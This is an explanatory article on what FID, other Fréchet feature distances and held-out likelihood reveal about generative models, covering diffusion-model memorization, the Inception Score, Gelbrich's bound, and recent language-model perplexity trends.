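# What FID, other Fréchet feature distances and likelihood bounds can and cannot tell you about a generative model

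## What a generative model is compared with

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples, such as photographs, recordings or molecules, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Developers mostly grade such models with two measures. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the means and covariances of real and generated images after an image-recognition network has turned them into vectors. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a real example, averaged over examples not used in training. Both are substitutes for comparing everything the model might generate with everything the real source might yield, which nobody can do in full.

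### Three distributions

A color image of height H and width W is an array of H × W × 3 numbers, which give the red, green and blue values of each pixel (Lu, 2026). A 32 by 32 pixel thumbnail is therefore one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. With 256 levels per value, there are about 10^7,398 possible thumbnails, and nearly all of them look like static.

The data distribution, p, gives each possible image the probability that some real source, such as the people who upload pictures to a certain website, will produce it next. Nobody has a formula for p. The developer has only a sample from it, say 1,000 photographs. This training set defines the empirical distribution, p̂, which gives each of the photographs probability 1/1,000 and everything else probability zero. The model distribution, q, gives the probability that the trained model will generate each image. *The Principles of Diffusion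 Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as choosing the network's parameters so that q is as close as possible to p.

But training has access only to p̂, and closeness to p̂ is a different goal. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) illustrates this with a lookup table. A program that stores the training photographs and returns one at random has a q identical to p̂, and every picture it returns is a real photograph, but it gives probability zero to any photograph outside the training set. How much the two goals differ depends on what one measures. The average brightness of 1,000 photographs will be close to that of the whole source, but hardly any new photograph will match one of the 1,000 pixel by pixel.

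A classifier, which sorts photographs into categories, is much easier to grade than a generative model. Each photograph in the held-out set (real examples kept back for testing) comes with a right answer, and accuracy is the share of answers that the classifier gets right. A generated picture has no right answer to check against, so a generative model has to be judged on its whole range of outputs. One excellent picture of a dog could come from a good model, from a model that generates nothing but dogs, or from the lookup table. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, add that a neural classifier can fit every one of its training labels and still do well on new photographs, whereas a generator that fits its training set perfectly just reproduces it.

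They divide success into novelty (the absence of copying) and fidelity (the quality and distributional accuracy of the samples). Generalization requires both. Pure noise has perfect novelty and no fidelity. They say a copier has high fidelity and no novelty, which is fair to how its pictures look but less so to its distribution, since it samples from p̂ rather than p.

### Two distances between distributions

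The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages, over real examples, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = E[log p(x) − log q(x)], with x drawn from p.

With logarithms to base 2, KL is the average number of extra bits needed to store data from p with a code designed for q. If the source yields only two pictures, a day scene and a night scene, equally often, and the model generates the day scene three times out of four, KL is ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or about 0.21 bits. If the model never generates the night scene, the second term is infinite, and so is KL.

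Minimizing KL therefore forces a model to put some probability wherever there are data, but penalizes probability in empty regions less. Theis and colleagues showed this by fitting a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. The fit with the lowest KL covered all the data and a good deal of empty space. Minimizing either of two other measures of discrepancy produced a Gaussian that matched one cluster and left out the rest.

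The 2-Wasserstein distance treats the comparison as a haulage problem. Think of p as a heap of sand that one has to reshape into q. The distance is the square root of the least average squared distance that the sand must travel:

W₂(p, q)² = min E‖x − y‖²,

where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing an x from p with a y from q. In the day-and-night example a quarter of the probability has to move from one picture to the other. If the two pictures lie a distance d apart, W₂² is d²/4 and W₂ is d/2. For the model that never generates the night scene, half the probability has to move and W₂ rises to about 0.71d, which is worse but finite. The distance d does not enter into KL at all. As Lai and colleagues explain, KL compares ratios of densities, while Wasserstein distances depend on the geometry of the space and remain meaningful when the two distributions do not overlap.

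KL needs densities, then, and W₂ needs only samples. For real photographs this does not help as much as one might hope. KL splits into two parts,

KL(p ‖ q) = NLL − H(p),

where NLL is −E[log q(x)] and H(p), the entropy of the data, is −E[log p(x)]. One can estimate the first part from held-out photographs if the model has a computable density. The second part depends on p, which is unknown. It is the same for every model, so a difference in NLL between two models is also their difference in KL, but the NLL of one model does not reveal how far that model is from perfect. There is a technical snag too. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, and a model with a continuous density can score arbitrarily well by piling density onto the whole numbers. Theis and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to add uniform noise to the pixels before scoring.

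W₂ is hard to estimate from samples. Even two separate sets of 1,000 real photographs would be far apart, because hardly any photograph in one set has a close match in the other, so a large distance between 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images may partly reflect the sample size. In high dimensions, larger samples reduce this effect very slowly, and the computation grows with the square of the number of samples, according to *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Strasman, 2026) therefore treats scores computed from finite samples as evaluation metrics and not as direct estimates of the theoretical distances.

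### Which models have a likelihood

The NLL can be computed only for some types of model. A neural network can output a number for any image, but those numbers form a probability distribution only if they add up to one over all possible images, and that sum is generally infeasible to compute in thousands of dimensions. Much of the variety among generative models comes from how they avoid computing it.

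Autoregressive models generate an image one value at a time, each conditional on the values before it. Each value is drawn from a small distribution, for instance over 256 levels, that sums to one by construction, so the product of the values' conditional probabilities is the exact probability of the image. Normalizing flows turn simple noise into images through an invertible function. Running the function backward gives the noise z that corresponds to an image x, and log q(x) is the log-density of z plus a correction for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around z. This is also exact, but the network's design is restricted because the function must be invertible.

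Variational autoencoders draw a hidden code at random and decode it into an image. Calculating the exact probability of an image would require a sum over every code that could have produced it, so developers instead compute a lower bound on the log-likelihood, called the variational bound. Diffusion models usually have such a bound too. Numerical methods can also obtain a density from a diffusion model, but Zhang and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for evaluation in high dimensions.

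Generative adversarial networks (GANs) do not provide a likelihood. A generator network turns noise into images and a second network learns to tell these from real ones, but neither gives a density. Evaluators who wanted one had to estimate it from samples. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes the common method, the Parzen window, which places a small Gaussian on each generated image and measures how much density the test images receive. This works poorly in high dimensions. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Theis and colleagues report that a crude model built by k-means clustering scored higher than samples from the true distribution, with a Parzen estimate of 313 nats against 243 (nats are units of natural logarithm, and higher is better). A GAN scored 225.

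### How a diffusion model works

Training a diffusion model begins with damage. Take a photograph x₀ and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value, which gives y = x₀ + σz. For small σ the result is a grainy photograph, for large σ it is static. A network D receives y and σ and outputs a guess at the clean photograph. The denoising loss is the average squared error of that guess,

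E‖D(y, σ) − x₀‖²,

over photographs, noise draws and noise levels, with some weighting of the levels. The guess with the least expected error is the average of all the clean photographs that might lie behind y, each weighted by its probability given y. Under heavy noise that average is a blur.

The blur is still informative. By a classical result known as Tweedie's formula, which Strasman uses to connect the two tasks, the best denoiser satisfies

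∇ log p_σ(y) = (D(y, σ) − y) / σ²,

where p_σ is the density of the noisy data. The left-hand side is the score function, an arrow at each point that gives the direction in which noisy photographs become more common. A network that has learned to denoise has thereby learned the score.

Suppose, for example, that the data take only two values, −a and +a, equally often. The best denoiser is D(y, σ) = a·tanh(ay/σ²). When σ is much larger than a, its output is close to zero, halfway between the two values. When σ is small, its output is close to +a for almost any positive y and close to −a for almost any negative y.

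To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level in steps. Sampling without randomness follows the probability flow ODE. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, where the time t equals the noise level, this equation amounts to

dx/dt = (x − D(x, t)) / t,

so that as t falls, the image moves at each step some of the way toward the current denoised guess. Each starting noise leads to exactly one image. Sampling with randomness pulls twice as hard toward the guess and adds a little fresh noise at every step, so that the same start can end in different images.

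With the exact score and infinitely small steps, both procedures have the same distribution at every noise level and end at the data distribution. In practice, the score is approximate, the steps are finite, and the starting noise does not quite have the right distribution. These are the three sources of error in Strasman's analysis. They can make the two procedures generate different distributions from the same network, so strictly speaking, q is defined by the network and its sampler together.

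Guidance changes q further, and does so deliberately. In the most common form, classifier-free guidance, the network makes one guess with the class label or text prompt c and another without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided guess = D(y, c) + w·(D(y, c) − D(y)).

At w = 0 there is no guidance. Higher values make the samples match the prompt more clearly but usually reduce their variety. Marion and Wu note that guidance improves how the images look but worsens the likelihood, so changing w alone can move the two kinds of score in opposite directions.

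If −a and +a in the two-value example are only the two examples in a training set, not the whole source, the same tanh denoiser still minimizes the training loss, and exact sampling with it returns only −a or +a. With 1,000 photographs, the score of a mixture of 1,000 Gaussians, one around each photograph, minimizes the training loss, and sampling with that score gives near-exact copies of the photographs. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the true score function does not minimize the denoising loss on a finite training set.

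*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) therefore argues that diffusion models generalize because training does not reach the minimum. Its experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images, support this. The losses on training and validation images fell together at first and separated when the model began to copy training images. Copying began later with larger training sets, roughly in proportion to their size. A falling training loss alone is thus not evidence that q is approaching p.

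### Features, and three views of evaluation

Any comparison of samples needs a measure of distance between two images, and raw pixel distance is a bad one. Theis and colleagues cut a 28-by-28 window out of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and slid it diagonally, one pixel at a time. The pictures looked almost the same after each shift, but in the examples they show, a shift of two pixels was enough to make a different photograph the nearest neighbour.

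A feature extractor is meant to give a steadier description of each image. It is a fixed network, pretrained on some other task, that turns an image into a vector of numbers. If the network is a classifier, evaluators use the values from one of its inner layers instead of its final label. FID uses the classifier Inception-v3, while Zhang and colleagues mostly use SSCD, a network built to detect copied images. The choice of extractor matters because the comparison misses anything the extractor discards. If real and generated images have different feature distributions, their image distributions must also differ, but the image distributions can still differ when the feature distributions match.

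Researchers disagree about what to compare a generative model with. Some use feature distances to compare generated images with a reference set of real ones, often the training set itself. This requires only the model's output, so it can score a GAN and a normalizing flow on the same scale. Others prefer held-out likelihood, which scores the model's density by the probability it gives to real examples outside the training set, though for many models they can compute only a bound. A third group argues for measuring generalization directly, as the distance from q to p, and separately from the distance to p̂. Because p is unknown for real photographs, Zhang and colleagues construct a case where it is known. They use one trained diffusion model as the source, train a second on a finite set of its outputs, and then generate from both with the same starting noise.

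## The case for Fréchet feature distances

The case for feature distances starts from the idea that an evaluation should look at what a model generates, because people who use an image generator see its images, not its densities. Two models with the same range of outputs are equally good for the user, however they work internally. Samples are also the only thing that every generative model can supply. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) took this view in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*. They wanted to generate images that people find realistic, and said that high likelihood on test data was not their primary goal.

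The obvious way to pursue that goal is to ask people. Salimans and colleagues paid online annotators to tell generated images from real ones, and on CIFAR-10 the annotators were wrong 21.3% of the time. But the results depended on the task setup and the annotators' motivation. Annotators who received feedback on their mistakes learned to spot the flaws, which made the same model look much worse. An automatic metric at least gives everyone the same score on the same images.

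The defenders measure distance with learned features. The two-pixel shift that misled pixel distance in the experiment by Theis and colleagues should matter much less to a network trained to classify objects. The network has to treat the original and the shifted copy alike, because they have the same label, but still separate a dog from a truck.

The most direct evidence that this helps comes from audio. In *Fréchet Audio Distance*, Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018) damaged music recordings in known ways, such as adding noise or echo or changing the speed. They then played people two versions of the same five-second clip and asked which sounded more like a studio recording. Their Fréchet distance, computed on the features of an audio classifier, had a correlation of 0.52 with the human ratings. Three measures computed on the signal itself did worse: 0.39 for the signal-to-distortion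 ratio, −0.01 for a distance between frequency spectra and −0.15 for cosine distance. Changes of speed show why, because even slight ones raised the cosine distance to 1, its value for unrelated signals, while the Fréchet distance almost always grew with the size of the change. However, a correlation of 0.52 is only moderate, and the test used damaged recordings rather than the output of a generative model.

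### The Inception Score

FID had a predecessor that used the same classifier differently. For each generated image x, Inception returns p(y|x), its probabilities for the possible labels y. Salimans and colleagues wanted these to be concentrated on a few labels, as a sign that the image contains a recognizable object. They also wanted p(y), the average of these probabilities over all generated images, to be spread over many labels, as a sign of variety. The Inception Score combines the two:

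IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] ).

Suppose a model generates images of ten classes equally often, and the classifier is certain of the class of each image. Every KL term is then log 10, and the score is 10, the maximum. A model that always generates the same image has p(y|x) = p(y), so its score is 1. Salimans and colleagues reported that the score agreed very well with human judgment, and recommended using about 50,000 images because part of the score measures diversity.

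This formula does not use real images. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) points out that a model that generates a single image per class can have a perfect Inception Score. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) concludes that the score "fails to provide useful guidance when comparing models".

### How to compute FID

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID to fix this in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. Their paper was mainly about a way to train GANs, and they needed a score to show that it worked. They were wary of likelihood because it depends heavily on assumptions about noise in the real data and because single examples can dominate it. Computing FID takes four steps.

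1. Pass all the training images through Inception-v3. For each image, record the 2,048 values of the last pooling layer, which comes just before the network assigns labels.
2. Average these vectors to get the mean m_r. Then compute the covariance matrix C_r, a table of 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns that records how strongly each pair of features varies together. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature.
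3. Generate 50,000 images and compute their mean m_g and covariance C_g in the same way.
4. Combine the four results:

FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr( C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½ ).

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The square root of a matrix is a matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself. The first term measures how far apart the centers of the two sets of features are, and the second measures how differently the sets are spread. FID is zero only if the means and the covariances both agree. A covariance matrix of this size has about 2.1 million distinct entries, so the single number summarizes quite a detailed comparison.

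Two distributions are equal if every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. Polynomials can serve as such a family. Heusel and colleagues stopped at degree two for practical reasons, and they applied the polynomials to Inception features instead of pixels so that the averages would concern things relevant to vision. The degree-one averages give the mean, and the degree-two averages add the covariance.

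A single feature makes the formula easy to follow, because it then reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on that feature, and generated images have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.5, then

FD = (0 − 0.5)² + (1 − 1.5)² = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

With two features, correlations start to count. Suppose that one feature responds to beaks and the other to feathers. Scale both to mean 0 and variance 1. In real photographs they have a correlation of 0.8, since beaks and feathers usually come together. A model generates both in the right amounts but independently, so some of its beaks end up on cats. Each feature taken alone has an FD of zero. Taken together, the real features have a variance of 1.8 in the direction in which both rise and 0.2 in the direction in which one rises as the other falls,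 whereas the generated features have a variance of 1 in each direction. Hence

FD = (√1.8 − 1)² + (√0.2 − 1)² ≈ 0.117 + 0.306 ≈ 0.42.

FD thus registers a fault that no inspection of single features would find.

### Where the formula comes from

The name causes some confusion because geometers use "Fréchet distance" for a way to compare two curves. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces FID instead to a 1957 paper in which the mathematician Maurice Fréchet asked how far apart two probability distributions are. The case he worked out most fully is now called the 2-Wasserstein distance, which pairs each value from one distribution with a value from the other.

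Let the means be a and b, the standard deviations s and t, and let r be the correlation between X and Y under a given pairing. Then

E(X − Y)² = (a − b)² + s² + t² − 2str.

Only r depends on the pairing, so the best pairing is the one with the highest correlation. For two Gaussians, r can reach 1, and the result is (a − b)² + (s − t)². In the example above, that pairing sends each value x to 0.5 + 1.5x. Fréchet noted that the same formula holds for any two distributions that have the same shape once standardized, such as two uniform distributions.

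In 1982, Dowson and Landau extended the formula to Gaussians in any number of dimensions, and FID uses their version. The formula gives the squared distance, so the distance itself is the square root of the FID. An FID of 40 therefore means twice the distance of an FID of 10.

### FD does not need Gaussian features

Many descriptions of these scores say that they assume Gaussian features. *Camera Trajectory Generation* (2025), a survey of methods for planning camera movements, says this about the video version of FID, and Lucic and colleagues say it about FID itself. The wording goes back to Heusel and colleagues, who wrote that they assumed a Gaussian because it has the greatest entropy for a given mean and covariance. If FD depended on this assumption, that would be a problem, because Inception's pooled features are averages of non-negative values and so cannot be exactly Gaussian.

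But the assumption is needed for only one reading of the number. Fréchet's equation for E(X − Y)² holds for any two distributions with finite variances, and r can never exceed 1. So (a − b)² + (s − t)² is the least that the squared 2-Wasserstein distance can be, whatever the shapes. The argument for vectors is similar. For any pairing of real and generated features,

E‖X − Y‖² = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr C_r + Tr C_g − 2 Tr K,

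where K holds the covariances between the entries of X and those of Y. K cannot be just anything, because C_r, C_g and K together must form a valid covariance matrix for the pair. That condition limits Tr K to at most Tr (C_r C_g)^½. Two Gaussians always have a pairing that reaches the limit. Other distributions may fall short of it but can never exceed it, so

W₂² ≥ FD.

This is Gelbrich's 1990 bound. *Adapted Optimal Transport between Filtered Gaussian Processes* (2026) restates it, requiring only that the average squared length of the feature vectors be finite. According to Wu, the two sides are equal when both distributions are ellipsoidal and differ only in center and linear stretch. Examples include two Gaussians and uniform distributions on two ellipsoids.

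Other researchers use the bound without claiming that their data are Gaussian. *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020) compares labeled datasets by replacing the examples under each label with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance. The resulting distance takes less compute to calculate and, by Gelbrich's bound, never exceeds the exact one.

Treating FD as the full distance between two distributions requires a Gaussian-type assumption. *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (Fang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Many current image generators produce a compressed code, called a latent, which a decoder turns into an image. The paper gives an upper bound on the FID of generated images in terms of two other quantities: the FID of real images after encoding and decoding, and the Fréchet distance between the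 latents of real images and the generated latents. The theorem assumes that the latents are Gaussian. It needs this or a similar assumption because the bound must start from the full distance between the latents, and the Fréchet distance could be smaller than that if the latents were not Gaussian.

Given the exact feature means and covariances of the whole data distribution and the whole model distribution, a positive FD would prove that the feature distributions differ, and therefore that the image distributions differ too. It would also give a lower bound on the distance between the feature distributions. An FD of zero would prove only that the means and covariances agree, which, as *What FID Hides* (2026) notes, can be true of distinct distributions. In practice, however, FD is estimated from finite samples, and the estimate is usually positive even when the two distributions are identical.

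### What the early tests found

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging 50,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and measuring their FID against the whole collection. The six kinds of damage, each applied at three strengths, were blending in Gaussian noise, blurring, covering parts of the face with black rectangles, swirling the image, turning random pixels black or white, and replacing some of the faces with pictures from ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 object classes. FID rose steadily with the strength of the damage in all six tests.

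For comparison, they subtracted the Inception Score from its maximum, so that it too should rise as the images got worse. This converted score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell. The test that replaced faces with pictures from 1,000 classes was rather unfavorable to the Inception Score, since such pictures make the predicted labels more varied, and the score rewards variety. But the score is also criticized for this, because it is computed without the real data and so can't take into account that a collection of faces should contain only faces.

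Even the mildest level of random pixel damage in these tests changed a tenth of the pixels, so the results show that FID detects gross faults, but not that it can rank two good models. Heusel and colleagues also said that FID agrees with human judgment. In support, they printed generated faces with FIDs from 500 down to 3 for readers to compare, but reported no human ratings.

Lucic and colleagues tested whether FID detects missing variety. They split real images from CIFAR-10 and from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, into two groups and removed some of the ten classes from one group. The remaining images were still real, so their quality had not dropped, but FID was very sensitive to the missing classes. FID can also detect a loss of variety within a class, which the Inception Score cannot.

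The formula explains this sensitivity. Suppose a model gets every feature's mean right but shrinks the standard deviation in every direction to a fraction c of its correct value. Its covariance matrix is then c²C_r, and FD is (1 − c)² Tr C_r. At c = 1/2, FD is a quarter of the total variance of the real features. If every generated image has the same, average features, then c = 0 and FD equals the total variance. Too much variety also raises FD, so a developer cannot tell from FD alone whether a model's images vary too little or too much.

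Lucic and colleagues also tested how much FID scores depend on Inception. They recomputed FID for models trained on CelebA, using features from VGG, another image classifier. The two versions ranked the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.9 among models with an FID below 200. This is somewhat reassuring, but VGG was also trained on ImageNet labels, and they left open whether FID would hold up with a network trained on a different task. The agreement also doesn't show whether either network captures what people see.

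### The same recipe for video, sound and molecules

The formula is not specific to images. Anyone with a network that turns some kind of item into vectors can compute the means and covariances of those vectors, and researchers in several fields have done so.

| Score | What it compares | Source of the features | That network's original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | Images | Inception-v3 | Naming the object in a photograph |
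| Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) | Video clips | I3D | Recognizing human actions |
| Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) | Music and other sound | VGGish | Classifying the sound of videos |
| Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD) | Molecules | ChemNet | Predicting biological activity |
| Fréchet Protein Structure Distance (FPSD) | Protein structures | A fold classifier | Naming the type of fold |

Video shows why the feature network has to suit the material. *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) to detect wrong motion even when the individual frames look fine. A network that processes one frame at a time is poorly suited to this, so FVD uses I3D, an extension of the Inception design that processes a whole clip. The researchers tested it on real videos that they had damaged in two ways. In some, they added faults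 within each frame, such as blur or black rectangles. In others, they left the frames intact but swapped their order, interleaved several videos, or cut from one video to another partway through. I3D features detected both kinds of damage, while a baseline that averaged ordinary Inception features over the frames was generally worse at detecting the faults in time. FVD also agreed well with human judgments in a large study.

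Older video scores compare each generated frame with the correct one, so they cannot evaluate a model that generates a scene from scratch. Older audio scores have the same limitation because they need a clean copy of the recording being tested. A Fréchet distance needs only a collection of good examples, but it inherits the biases of the network that computes its features. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) found that FVD increases only slightly when the motion is badly corrupted, and traced this to the I3D features.

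Fang and colleagues compute a Fréchet distance directly on the 4,096 numbers in an image generator's latents, without a separate recognition network. In a family of three generators, this distance fell from 103.64 for the smallest to 91.55 for the largest, and the generators with lower latent distances also had lower FIDs for their finished images.

### Why developers keep using them

Much of the appeal of Fréchet feature distances is that they take little computation. To compute FID, developers pass each image through a fixed network once and then do some matrix algebra. The time the algebra takes does not depend on the number of images, unlike the time needed to estimate the 2-Wasserstein distance directly. Developers can also compute the reference set's statistics once and store them. FID is quick enough to track during training, and Heusel and colleagues computed it after every 1,000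 updates of one of their GANs. Unterthiner and colleagues used FVD to compare 3,000 video models.

A score that applies to every model also allows broad comparisons. Lucic and colleagues trained seven kinds of GAN and a variational autoencoder on the same data, with 100 random choices of settings for each, then retrained the best version of each 50 times. On CelebA the best GAN had an average FID of 30.0 and the autoencoder 85.7. No comparison of likelihoods could have included the GANs. Because FID takes little compute and applies to all these models, the study could also show that most of the GANs could reach similar scores with enough tuning. Several supposed improvements in method might therefore owe more to computing budget than to new ideas.

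A final reason to use FID is that developers have reported it since 2017, so a new model's score can be compared with nearly a decade of earlier ones. A better score would lack that record. Fang and colleagues still treat the FID of generated images as the result to be predicted, and they recommend their own diagnostic because it ranks models in almost the same order. The earlier scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same reference set, image processing and number of samples. Unterthiner and colleagues call using the same number of samples critical.

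## The case for held-out likelihood, and how it relates to sample quality

Held-out likelihood depends only on a model's density, so the evaluator doesn't need to generate samples, as they would for a Fréchet distance. Its appeal is mainly theoretical. It reflects the difference between the full data and model distributions, without first summarizing them by means and covariances.

### Entropy plus divergence

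The link between NLL and KL takes one line to derive. Adding and subtracting log p(x) splits the expected NLL on new data in two:

E[−log q(x)] = E[−log p(x)] + E[log p(x) − log q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The first term is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows p exactly. The second is the amount that the model's errors add to the expected score. KL is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so no model can have a lower expected score than the true distribution.

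Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and a model puts this probability at 0.6. The model's log loss is −log₂ 0.6 = 0.737 bits on heads and −log₂ 0.4 = 1.322 bits on tails, so its average loss is 0.7 × 0.737 + 0.3 × 1.322 = 0.912 bits per toss. The entropy of the coin is 0.881 bits. The KL divergence is 0.7 log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.6) + 0.3 log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.4) = 0.031 bits, and the two add up to the average loss of 0.912 bits.

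| Model's probability of heads | Entropy of the coin | KL | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 |
| 0.6 | 0.881 | 0.031 | 0.912 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1.000 |

Someone who does not know the true probability can still estimate the last column from a long run of tosses. The second model beats the third by 0.088 bits, which is also the difference between their KLs, since the entropy cancels. But one cannot tell from the 0.912 alone that only 0.031 of it is due to the model's error. Scores on different data also cannot be compared to judge which model is better. A perfect model of a fair coin scores 1 bit, which is worse than the second model's score on this coin, even though the second model is flawed.

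The same caution applies to images. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) reports upper bounds on NLL for ImageNet of 3.01 bits per dimension at 32×32 pixels, 2.91 at 64×64 and 2.59 at 128×128. Neighboring pixels resemble each other more in a larger image, so the entropy per value is probably lower, and the lower bounds don't necessarily mean that the model is closer to the data.

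### What speaks for the score

With logarithms to base 2, the NLL of a model of whole-number pixel values is the average number of bits needed to store an image without loss, using a code designed for that model. Theis and colleagues give this as the reason NLL is meaningful outside benchmarks. FID has no comparable interpretation. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues reach 2.50 bits per dimension, compared with 8 bits for an uncompressed color value. At that rate, a thumbnail takes 960 bytes instead of 3,072.

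The logarithm also heavily penalizes a model for leaving out part of the data. Suppose that 1% of photographs are night scenes, and that a model gives each of them a log-probability 5,000 bits too low. This adds 50 bits to the average negative log-likelihood per photograph, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Leaving out night scenes entirely shifts the mean of the features by only a hundredth of the distance between the mean for night scenes and the mean for the rest, so the squared mean term in the Fréchet distance is a ten-thousandth of that distance squared.

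Likelihood needs no feature extractor, so nobody has to decide in advance which properties of an image matter. Differences in NLL between models also do not depend on how the data is encoded. Rescaling the pixels, or converting them to another color system by an invertible formula, changes every model's log-density on a given image by the same amount. Feature distances, in contrast, depend on which network is used. However, likelihood includes every detail of the image, so faint noise counts as much as the shape of a face if it takes as many bits to describe.

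Finally, held-out likelihood tests a model on unseen data, as test accuracy does for a classifier. The lookup table of training photographs fails this test because its held-out NLL is infinite. Theis and colleagues give another reason to use likelihood, from semi-supervised learning, where a developer has many images but labels for only some of them. If a model describes images and labels jointly, fitting it to the unlabeled images means maximizing their likelihood, so likelihood is the natural objective there and not just a proxy for another goal.

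### Training scores and held-out scores

All this holds only for new data. Suppose a developer tosses the same coin ten times, gets eight heads and sets the model's probability of heads to 0.8. The model's NLL on those ten tosses is 0.722 bits per toss, below the coin's entropy of 0.881. On further tosses its NLL will average 0.922 bits, which is worse than that of the model with a probability of 0.6.

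The training score is optimistic because the developer chose the parameters to make it low. Training NLL equals H(p̂) + KL(p̂ ‖ q), where p̂ is the empirical distribution of the training set, so lowering it brings q closer to the training sample, including patterns that arose by chance. Held-out examples had no influence on q, so their average NLL is an unbiased estimate of H(p) + KL(p ‖ q), with a sampling error that shrinks as the held-out set grows. If developers compare hundreds of models on one held-out set and publish the best score, that score is again somewhat optimistic.

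When the training and held-out likelihoods are both exact, the gap between them is how much better the model scores training examples, on average, than new examples from the same source. The gap measures overfitting, not quality. A model that gives every possible thumbnail the same probability scores 8 bits per dimension on both sets, so its gap is zero, but its samples are random noise. A model that scores 2.5 bits on the training set and 3.0 on the held-out set has a gap of half a bit, but is still closer to the data than one that scores 3.4 on both. If either likelihood is only a bound, part of the gap may arise because one is looser than the other.

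### Language models, where the likelihood is exact

At the end of 2026, the most closely watched use of held-out likelihood is in language models. Most of these are autoregressive and generate tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another, so their likelihood is exact. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The evaluator gives the model the beginning of a text, looks up the probability it assigned to the actual next token, repeats this for every token and averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. The result is the NLL per token, also called log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or simply loss.

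On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own record of this number in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He describes pretraining a language model as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data, and proposes perplexity as a measure that developers could share and use in common safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A text of 10,000 tokens would take about 1,790 bytes to store with GPT-3.5 and 1,370 with the last model.

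Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed held-out set of code from OpenAI's own codebase, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organization METR. When the trend is fitted with two straight lines that meet in February 2026, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

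The models share a test set, so the entropy cancels and a fall of 0.23 from GPT-3.5 to the mathematical model is a fall of 0.23 nats per token in KL. The proportional improvement depends on the entropy of the code, which is unknown. If the entropy were 0.3 nats per token, the fall would have removed a third of the divergence, and if it were 0.6, the fall would have removed nearly three fifths.

This reading assumes that the tokens are comparable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's switch to another tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer pieces, each piece carries more information and the loss per token goes up, even if the probability of the whole text stays the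 same. Uncorrected, this would flatten the curve before 2026 and make the later break look sharper than it was. Measuring bits per character would avoid the problem. The post also reports a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artifact, which the blogger doubts, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small.

Here p is the distribution of OpenAI's code, not of language in general. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Because they were varying the training data, they did not think it fair to compare the models by their loss on one fixed set, and used a group of simple benchmarks instead. They found that better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. OpenAI's curve could also reflect changes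 in data, since a company that trains on more code, or on cleaner code, will probably get models that predict its own code better, whether or not they improve elsewhere. The KL to that code would really have fallen, but this wouldn't show that the KL to everything people write had fallen too.

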